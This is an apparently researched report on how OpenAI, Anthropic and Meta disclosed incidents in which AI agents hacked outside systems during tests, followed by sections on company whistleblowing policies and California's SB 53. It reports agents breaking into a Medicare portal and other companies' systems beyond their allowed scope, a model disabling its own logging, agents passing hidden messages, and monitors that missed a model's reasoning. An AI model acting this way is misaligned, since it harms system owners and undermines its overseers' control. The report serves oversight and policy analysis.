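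In the e-mail, OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which is a flaw in the recipient's software. It also disclosed that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files and create a small test file on the server, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But vulnerability reports usually come from someone who has found a flaw and wants the owner to fix it, whereas OpenAI's own agent had already used this one to access the server.

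Services Australia handled the message as its label suggested. Staff set out to confirm that the vulnerability was "valid", and the agency's head of information security alerted other executives to "a potential vulnerability". Checking first is sensible when anyone can write to an inbox. Where the message was sent may therefore have mattered as much as how it was worded, and because both encouraged routine treatment, their effects cannot be separated.

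A plainer message might have read: "An AI agent we were testing broke into your Medicare statistics server on 19 June and read files that are not public. We have found no sign that it reached patient records. As far as we know, the hole it used is still open. Please pass this to your head of security today." Even a clerk with no technical training, reading it in a public inbox, could have seen that it was urgent.

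### What OpenAI said about the delay

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected parties, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of the incident as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their "technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

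OpenAI may have waited until September because it wanted more facts. It sent the e-mail to a security inbox, and not to someone who could brief the prime minister, because it saw the incident as technical. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it first treated the Hugging Face attack as a security matter. Engineers who think they have found a software flaw will naturally write to other engineers, but a foreign company's agent inside a government health system is also a diplomatic problem.

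As a further reason, Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary disclosures. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company had a threshold that allowed it to stay silent, whereas here it seems to have had no settled rule, so saying nothing was the default until somebody decided otherwise. The reports of the hearing do not establish who at OpenAI knew about the incident between 12 August and 10 September, who approved the e-mail, or who chose the address. The documents tabled in November trace the message through the Australian government almost hour by hour, but give far less detail about OpenAI's deliberations.

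The number of cases may have contributed. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old records. A portal with no patient data may have looked less urgent than other cases. Kwon did not offer this explanation, so it is a guess.

Waiting for the facts has some merit, because early accounts are often wrong and a government may spend days on a false alarm. But Services Australia could have helped to establish the facts from its own records. The flaw was still there when its staff tested for it in September, so anybody else who found it could have used it throughout the 29 days. If a victim hasn't noticed an intrusion, the response depends on the developer reporting it. Kwon agreed that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail, and the two organisations that Anthropic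 first reached had not noticed theirs either.

On 5 September, OpenAI said that incidents like the one in which its agents took over wiki sites as message boards showed the need for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Its security team had by then known about the Medicare portal incident for more than three weeks, but OpenAI had not yet told Australia. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

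Kwon said OpenAI would now notify an affected party even before it fully understood what had happened, and would use several routes to reach different parts of a government. He pointed to a later hack in New South Wales, which OpenAI had reported to the state government within 48 hours. He credited real-time monitoring for this, so the improvement was at least partly in detection. The hack also came about a week before the hearing, when OpenAI had a strong reason to report quickly. Anthropic told the same hearing that it would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner", and both companies said they would welcome a law requiring such reports.

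### "Misconfiguration", "unauthorised access" and "breach"

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all used the word "misconfiguration" for the tests that Irregular ran. The word means that a setting was wrong, and it suggests that correcting the setting solves the problem. It does not convey that anyone outside the test was harmed. A manager who reads "misconfiguration in an evaluation environment" will probably forward the message to the engineers who maintain that environment, and they have no reason to think of calling an outside company.

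Meta also attributed the mistake to Irregular. Its statement began "A misconfiguration by Irregular", as quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. This may be accurate, but it could lead readers to think that Irregular should also do the notifying. The statement then said that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability" in another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the company's internal systems, which most people would not infer from Meta's phrase.

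Anthropic blamed the open connection partly on "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It did not say what the two had misunderstood, but the word implies a failure of communication as well as a technical one. Anthropic also said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Anthropic used the term "unauthorised access" alongside "misconfiguration". "Unauthorised access" implies that the affected system had an owner who had not given permission and who should therefore be told. The term doesn't describe what the model intended. It resembles the wording of computer crime laws in many countries, which may be one reason companies hesitate to use it.

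The press usually called the incident a "breach" or "hack", and iTnews used a stronger word in its headline, *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. Readers often take "breach" to mean that personal data was stolen, which OpenAI says did not happen here. The word may therefore overstate the harm, but it makes the need to notify someone obvious. OpenAI's term, "vulnerability", had the opposite effect. None of these words determines whether the law required a report. In an article on the wiki incident, Fortune (2026) noted that no US legislation required one but that the EU's AI Act might.

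Anthropic later changed its mind about the cause. In July, it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test), mainly because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September, after further experiments, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had been reckless. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

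Anthropic released its July account quickly and gave that as one reason its first analysis was limited. Having to correct the account later was acceptable, because the affected organisations needed to know that a model had been in their systems more than they needed to know why. An early notice could state which model got in, when, and what it touched, and leave the cause open. Calling the cause operational also carries a risk inside the company, because alignment researchers may then assume that somebody else is responsible for the matter. Anthropic avoided this because it still went on to investigate the models' behaviour.

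### What Anthropic changed in August

On 31 August, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own, but both had resumed with new safeguards. During internal tests, a classifier (an automatic filter) now monitors for attempts to leave the test environment or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so an employee no longer has to notice the problem and persuade somebody to stop the test.

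The company had already spent much of the spring on security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It acknowledged that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts, after the tests were over. Its staff were looking for danger in the systems they ran themselves, and may have seen a contractor's sandbox as the contractor's responsibility.

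Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices. Testers should confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and monitor the model continuously. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no internet access is false if someone has left a connection open. If a model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. The published practices do not specify whether that person works for the tester or for Anthropic, and they set no deadline for telling Anthropic or the owner of an affected system. The practices should make another incident less likely, but they omit much of what the engineer in the invented example needed to know.

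The post also describes a failure of escalation inside Anthropic's training process. Automatic monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's rule for severe alerts also depends on telling real problems from false positives, and Anthropic's experience suggests that reviewers can get this wrong even when no attack is under way.

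In another case, Anthropic acted on a vague sign. In February, it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It discarded three days of training and changed the environments that had produced the habit. Like the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, the staff were responding to odd behaviour, but here the company gave up work because of it. Three days is a small loss, however, and the post does not state who made the decision or whether anyone objected.

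Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have caught two of the three incidents it disclosed in July. They missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The filter that blocks actions during a test, however, reliably caught that kind of behaviour.

METR's investigation of the four incidents may add to the public record. Its initial agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack excluded the staff's response, but this time it will have access to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. METR could therefore ask what those employees and Irregular told each other about internet access before the tests began.

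## Company reporting policies: how the name given to a concern decides its route

An employee who gets no answer from her manager or a chat thread can turn to her company's formal reporting policy. Few AI companies publish theirs, but OpenAI (2026) released its current Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. Under this policy, a report is about either "Misconduct" or an "AI Safety Concern". OpenAI investigates misconduct under deadlines, but it reviews safety concerns less formally and with no deadline. What the employee calls the problem therefore determines much of how OpenAI handles her report.

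### Where misconduct ends and a safety concern begins

OpenAI distinguishes misconduct by people from concerns about what its technology might do. It defines misconduct as conduct that "violates law, regulation, or OpenAI policy" or endangers health and safety at work. Its examples include fraud, harassment and "intentional violations of AI policies". An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society", for example because a model behaves dangerously or has inadequate safeguards.

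Many problems fit both definitions, since unsafe technology is often the result of somebody skipping a step. OpenAI's list of safety concerns includes noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company handles severe risks from its models. If somebody ignored the framework on purpose, the noncompliance is also misconduct.

The word "intentional" is new. OpenAI's earlier policy (2024) listed any violation of company rules on the safe development, testing or use of AI as an example of misconduct. It treated "business or policy decisions", such as when to launch a product, as a separate matter for the team in charge of the subject. The 2026 policy gives safety concerns their own route, which can lead to the board. This is a clear improvement for someone who objects to a launch. But the change may also have moved accidental breaches of safety rules away from the investigators.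 An employee could argue that these still count as misconduct, because the general definition covers any violation of OpenAI policy, but if she goes by the examples, she will probably file them as safety concerns.

### The two routes side by side

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to start | Whichever recipient the person prefers | Normal business channels, such as research and launch discussions |
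| Recipients | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports | Compliance or the Integrity Line, at any time |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No deadline |
| Further news | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Who reviews it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance and "relevant subject matter experts"; OpenAI mentions no conflict check |
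| Formal investigation? | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
| What reviewers try to establish | Whether somebody broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Possible outcomes | Discipline, changes to policies, notice to the board's Audit Committee | Closing the matter as a properly made decision, or passing it to senior leaders, the SAG or the SSC |
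| Appeal | OpenAI describes none | OpenAI describes none |

OpenAI's stated goal in reviewing a safety concern is to find out whether "the right decision makers" have acted on sufficient information, and to inform or involve others if they haven't. Reviewers do not have to decide whether the model is safe. This limit is defensible, because a compliance officer should not overrule researchers on whether a bioweapons filter is good enough. But well-informed people with the proper authority can still make a dangerous decision.

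A review like this could have helped with Columbia, because the managers who met on 24 January had not heard how far the foam strike was outside the range the formula had been tested on. It would probably have done less for the two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about security. Those executives had the authority to decide and had answered the warning, so a reviewer could have closed the matter as a business decision. The safety route therefore works better for warnings that were lost or misunderstood than for warnings that someone understood and chose not to act on.

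### Who has the context?

OpenAI prefers normal channels for safety concerns because evaluating and resolving them "can be a high context endeavor", meaning it can take a lot of background knowledge. Suppose a new model answers 4 percent of dangerous chemistry questions in a test, and the old one answered 2 percent. Whether this matters depends on how hard the questions were, whether the answers were correct, whether a separate filter would catch them and who will have access to the model. A compliance officer would have to learn these things from the team that ran the test. Researchers might also discuss odd results less freely if any such result could turn into a compliance case.

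The drawback is that the people with the most context often made the decision or work for the person who did. Others may not know enough to start the conversation.

Contractors are in the weakest position. In a footnote, OpenAI tells them to report concerns to their primary employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. OpenAI expects the employer to pass these concerns on "as appropriate". The footnote belongs to the passage on misconduct and may not apply to safety concerns, but a contractor could easily take it as a general rule. Suppose a contractor who rates answers notices that the model has started to encourage extreme diets. No OpenAI employee has misbehaved, and it doesn't feel like an emergency, so she tells her supervisor at the staffing firm, who doesn't attend OpenAI's launch meetings and may not want to annoy a client.

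OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for staff who were present for the debate, but someone who joined last month cannot tell whether there was one and will probably give her colleagues the benefit of the doubt.

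Someone on another team may not know which decision to question. The security staff who traced the alert of 27 June 2026 to a hacking test saw the agents' message board, but may have known little about why the agents were supposed to work alone. Under the policy, anyone who is unsure how to raise a concern can go straight to Compliance. This gives contractors and outsiders a route, but they have to decide with little context that their worry deserves a formal report.

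Compliance needs context too, but OpenAI does not specify which experts Compliance staff consult or whether those experts must come from outside the team concerned. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The experts consulted may have changed as a result. If one of those groups also builds or launches models, Compliance could be asking a team to assess its own decision.

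### One observation, filed twice

Suppose the launch rules require two rounds of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. An engineer discovers that a model was released after only one round, although the launch checklist shows both as complete.

She could write, "Gap in our launch process: the second round of red-teaming did not finish before release." This closely matches one of OpenAI's examples of a safety concern. She should normally raise it with the launch team first, and if that doesn't resolve it, she can go to Compliance. An expert there explains that the product lead and a safety lead knew about the missing round and thought the first one was enough. Compliance can then conclude that the appropriate people made the decision and close the matter without finding out who filled in the checklist.

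Or she could write, "Somebody recorded the second round as complete, knowing that it was not." She is then alleging an intentional violation of an AI policy, which is misconduct. OpenAI should acknowledge her report within two business days, pick an investigator with no conflict of interest, and give the engineer an update by the thirtieth day. The investigator will collect earlier versions of the checklist and interview the people who edited it. If she is right, somebody may face discipline. But the investigator can finish the case without asking whether the model is dangerous, because the allegation is about a person's conduct.

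The second version should get a faster and more thorough response, but it requires her to accuse a colleague of dishonesty over one ticked box. OpenAI requires only a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred", and encourages people who are unsure to report anyway. Many engineers would still choose the milder version. Only accusations come with a deadline, so an impatient employee also has a reason to make one.

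She could avoid the choice by reporting what she knows: "The second round never finished but is marked complete on the checklist, and I don't know why. Please find out how this happened, and ask the safety team whether the model should stay in use." Compliance oversees the review of both kinds of report, so it could send each part to the right people. OpenAI does not explain who classifies a report that fits both definitions. Allowing one report to follow both routes would help.

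### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies. It reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside scholars and lawyers and sent the company its findings. On 27 January 2026, it gave a preliminary assessment of OpenAI's new policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*. OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew suggested that the policy could put pressure on other companies to follow.

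OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived, so the review may not have caused the changes.

The three critical improvements are the central role of Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the deadlines for replying to people who report concerns. The first addresses AIWI's objection that the legal team, whose main duty is to protect the company, controlled the old process. AIWI gave OpenAI too much credit for the deadlines. OpenAI mentions them only in its account of how it handles misconduct. The same is true of its offer to check afterwards whether some reporters have suffered retaliation, so a person who reports a dangerous model gets neither.

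The remaining gaps that AIWI lists include:

- An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.
- OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and executives.
- Only the section on the European Union requires a reporter's consent before the company reveals her identity.
- OpenAI does not make its promise against retaliation legally binding beyond what the law already requires. It might also claim legal privilege over its internal discussions of a report.
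- OpenAI publishes no figures on how often people use the channel or what happens to them.

AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down, and OpenAI's answers to a November 2025 survey give a reason to think so. The survey was run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. OpenAI named a board member or board committee among the possible recipients of a report, but neither its 2024 policy nor its 2026 policy lists the board. This discrepancy would matter to an employee with a complaint about the chief executive.

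AIWI advises people to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. It cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That share partly reflects how many people report internally first, which AIWI says happened in about three-quarters of the successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. An employer also has to know who complained before it can retaliate. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people used each route and how many of them faced retaliation. Legal advice is still sensible, since legal protection can depend on where a person reports and what she alleges.

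AIWI's head, Karl Koch, had become more critical of the company by October. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's latest dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's public commitments on severe risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the reporting policy does not cover other misconduct or every violation of law, which Anthropic said it handled under policies that were not yet public.

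Anthropic staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's own behaviour. A safety report therefore reaches a senior person who knows the subject, and missing context is less of a problem than at OpenAI. But the officer also approves decisions to train or release models, so a report could amount to a complaint about a decision the officer helped make.

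The channel also covers fewer kinds of danger. The evaluator in the first section, whose model switched off its own records, would have an AI safety concern under OpenAI's definition. At Anthropic, she could use the RSP channel only if she suspected that someone had broken a commitment in the RSP. To check, she would need the current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), because what counts as a breach changes whenever Anthropic rewrites a commitment. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July. She would also have to distinguish its recommendations for the whole industry from its procedures for Anthropic's own risk reports.

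Anthropic's policy goes further than OpenAI's in two respects. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with the policy and to have people inside and outside the company review it. Research partners and organisations that test its models also seem able to use the channel, though AIWI was still trying to confirm exactly who qualifies. This access would have been relevant to the incidents at Irregular if a tester had noticed the open connection.

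Anthropic staff may rarely need the formal route. In an online discussion of the anonymous line, an apparent employee said they would just post in whichever Slack channel seemed most appropriate. This resembles OpenAI's advice to try normal channels first, and it works if somebody with authority reads the channel.

Members of the public have other routes. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an e-mail address where users can report safety problems, a form for security flaws, and a bug bounty scheme.

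### Google, xAI, Meta and the ratings

Google relies mainly on a general code of conduct. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the code lists channels for raising concerns, forbids retaliation, and covers contractors as well as employees. Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, has no public whistleblowing policy of its own.

Google made much stronger claims in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. It said it would acknowledge a report within 7 days, provide updates within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and that a person could go to leaders or regulators if it missed these deadlines. If that is true, somebody with a safety concern has a clearer right to an answer at Google than at OpenAI. But Google's internal policies are private, so outsiders cannot check these claims. The institute seems to have been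 cautious about them, since its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies, including Google, zero for acknowledging reports within seven days and for offering an appeal. OpenAI has since adopted the two-day target for misconduct reports, but neither of its policies offers an appeal.

xAI's answers changed a good deal within four months. In July 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that its HR department ran the channel, that investigations needed management's approval and that nobody could report anonymously. By November, the compliance or legal department was in charge, investigations no longer needed approval, and xAI accepted anonymous reports. But the concerns it covered had apparently narrowed. In July, they included credible safety concerns that broke no specific rule, and in November only violations of laws and regulations. Different people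 may have filled in the two forms. If the answers are accurate, the later channel was more independent but of no use to an employee who was worried about a model that was dangerous and legal.

Meta did not take part in either survey. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, replied when Transformer asked, for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whether they would publish a policy for their AI staff. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which calls on companies to publish their policies, credits Meta and the French developer Mistral only with disclosing that they have an internal policy. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the institute's questions on whistleblowing. One AI company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a letter demanding that it stop its campaign for publication.

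Other comparisons measure different things but also show that the companies differ widely. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* examined what seven companies disclose and found wide variation in which concerns they cover, how they protect reporters and how independent the reviewers are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on "speak-up culture". Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90 percent, Microsoft and xAI 75, and OpenAI 25. Most of the others scored 10 or less.

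The researchers scored only what each company had written in its safety framework, so the scores show very little about what happens to people who report concerns. OpenAI's low score is therefore misleading as a measure of how the company treats its staff. Its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but does not promise to protect reporters from retaliation, a promise OpenAI had made in a separate document in 2024. xAI's high score comes from a promise in its framework to protect people who report breaches of the framework, but the reporting procedures the company described in July 2025 were weak.

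### Do staff know and trust the channels?

There is little evidence on whether the people these policies cover would use them. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reports that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's internal system. In its anonymous survey, one respondent felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that a manager would automatically learn that an employee had taken training on how to report.

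AIWI does not state in its appeal how many people it questioned or how it worded the questions, so "a large share" could mean 6 people out of 10 or 60 out of 100. People who distrust their employer may also be more willing to talk to an organisation for whistleblowers. The answers show that some insiders have these fears, but not how common the fears are. A company could find out by asking a random sample of its staff where they would report a model that worried them and what they think would happen to them afterwards.

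The fear of subtle consequences is hard to remove by rewriting a policy. OpenAI counts isolating someone or singling them out as retaliation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If an engineer reports a rushed launch and gets a poor review three months later, her manager can describe the review as honest feedback, and she and Compliance may be unable to prove otherwise.

Many employees evidently prefer to talk among themselves. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, one former colleague wrote in a staff chat, "It's what we've all been saying". The newspaper spoke to a dozen employees of several companies, who described discussions in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of them said some workers were also urging top executives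 to pause development. These employees objected to the speed of AI development, and an objection that broad is hard to put in a form that a compliance team could review.

OpenAI lists the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as an example of misconduct, presumably to protect its secrets and preserve its records. An employee who moved a safety discussion to an encrypted app could therefore be accused under the same policy that is supposed to help her.

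James Ball, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, wrote in Transformer that nearly all of them had raised their concern informally, usually more than once, and then tried an official channel before going to the press. If AI staff behave similarly, a formal report will often come from someone whom colleagues have already ignored, and sending that person back to the normal channels would be a mistake.

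### A channel that has to settle the disagreement

OpenAI warns staff that it may not resolve every safety concern to their "complete satisfaction". No company could promise that, but a company can try to resolve disagreements as well as hear them. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes reporting mechanisms, which make leaders aware of a dissenting view but place little obligation on them to respond, from resolution mechanisms, which aim to reach consensus on a contested issue. US agencies tend to use resolution mechanisms for technical disputes. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends one for a government-run AI project because the most serious disagreements there would probably be about technical safety.

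Hastings-Woodhouse's model is the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power in the United States. An employee could use it to report a possible safety failure at a power plant. Three people review the case, ideally people who know the technical subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal if they think the panel has not dealt with the concern. For the AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse adds the representative for anonymous dissenters mentioned earlier. The paper notes that staff have sometimes suffered retaliation for using government dissent channels, although most agencies forbid such retaliation.

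In the red-teaming example, the panel would have to decide whether one round was enough, which is what the engineer wanted to know. Under OpenAI's policy, neither of her two reports was certain to get her an answer. Anonymity would be harder to protect. If only four people knew that the second round never finished, her manager could probably guess who had raised the concern even if a representative kept her name out of the discussion.

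A company might also struggle to find three suitable reviewers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests members of an internal audit team, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, a score of zero for internal audit of AI risks in their frameworks. Experts from another research team could do the job if their bonuses did not depend on the launch. Even with suitable reviewers, the company might release the model before the panel finishes.

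The paper addresses urgency separately, proposing that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Somebody could abuse this power to sabotage the project, so Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a weaker version in which staff request a pause and a compliance or risk team must answer quickly. A commercial company would probably accept the weaker version more readily, but it again leaves open how soon the team must answer.

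### Asking an outside expert first

Some people don't report because they are unsure whether they have found a real problem. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for them. An insider can use a secure platform to anonymously ask independent experts a question, and she and AIWI choose the experts together. She has to phrase the question without revealing confidential information.

The evaluator from the first section might ask, "If a model switched off its own logging during a test and later switched it back on, how worried would you be, and what would you check next?" An answer could keep her from reporting something trivial, or give her the right term and the courage to use it. New employees and contractors could benefit even more because they have fewer colleagues to ask.

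When it announced its current policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A question to a private expert may not be protected, so she would have to leave out the name of the model, the test and perhaps the most telling part of the transcript. The expert could then judge only the general case, without knowing which other safeguards the company has or whether anyone there has already looked into the problem.

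## California's frontier AI law: how definitions decide who may report and what must be reported

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets a minimum for AI companies' reporting policies, which companies can otherwise change whenever they like. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires developers to report certain incidents to the state and protects some employees who report dangers. Whether either part applies depends on how the law defines a few terms. On 10 August 2026, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

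*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, the legal research institute LawAI identified only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, from public information, and counted only OpenAI as large (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*).

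### Three definitions

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
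- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out some large dangers. LawAI points out that a model might threaten hundreds of lives at different times and in different ways without posing a catastrophic risk under the law, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count either, whatever its size.

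A "critical safety incident" is something that has already happened. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

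Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it is easy to overlook. Legislative staff prepared a background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), which summarises the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages. An engineer who relied on this summary would conclude that a model's deception needs reporting only if it causes one of these harms.

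A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could cover either a large share of a company's staff, including anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

To determine which employees are covered, SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" separately in the state's Labor Code. That definition also includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. This widens the group of covered employees but not the company's duty to report. An engineer who guards the weights is therefore probably a covered employee, although her company does not have to report a theft to the state if it costs the company $20 million but injures nobody.

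### What companies must do

| Duty | Which developers? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Large ones | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
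| Tell covered employees about their rights | All frontier developers | By a permanent workplace notice or a written notice each year, among other ways |
| Run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports from covered employees | Large ones | At all times |
| Update the person who made the report on the investigation and any action taken | Large ones | Monthly |
| Share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors | Large ones | At least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses |

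The monthly update is stricter than OpenAI's published policy, which sets no deadline for news about a safety concern. The quarterly rule matters more for escalation, because a report must reach the board even if every manager along the way thought it unimportant. But the rule is slow, because a company could lawfully take more than six weeks to tell its directors, and only about six weeks passed between the first signs OpenAI's team saw in late May 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face.

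Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the law does not define discovery. Suppose an engineer sees an event on 1 June that meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and the company's lawyers hear about it on 1 July. If the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, the deadline was 16 June. If discovery requires someone to recognise the event as a critical safety incident, poor internal communication gives a company more time to report.

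A report to the state must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Requiring plain wording is sensible, given how Services Australia handled an e-mail about a "security vulnerability".

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

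In court, the employee must show that her report contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons if she had not reported. A manager who gives an employee a poor review after a safety report could no longer defend it just by calling it honest feedback.

LawAI found that covered employees may use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion may therefore have no claim under this part of the law if the company identifies and punishes her.

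### One observation, three people

An evaluator is testing how well AI agents can hack. The agents are supposed to work alone, but she finds that they have been leaving one another messages on a shared server. The agents have not reached anything outside the company, and nobody has been hurt.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, so they do not apply. The fourth has three conditions, and the first is that the agents used deceptive techniques. This is hard to argue if they posted openly with a login the company had given them, but much easier if they disguised the messages to get them past a monitor. The second condition, that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it, is probably met because the evaluator designed her test to measure hacking. It would not be met if she had designed the test to find out whether agents would secretly cooperate.

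The third condition is the hardest to meet, because she would have to explain how some messages on a server demonstrate a materially greater risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. The company will most likely conclude that it has nothing to report.

Her wording can influence this conclusion. If she writes that the agents "are sharing hints", a company lawyer has no reason to think of the fourth kind of incident. If she wrote instead that the agents "disguised their messages so that our monitor would not flag them", the lawyer would at least look up that kind of incident.

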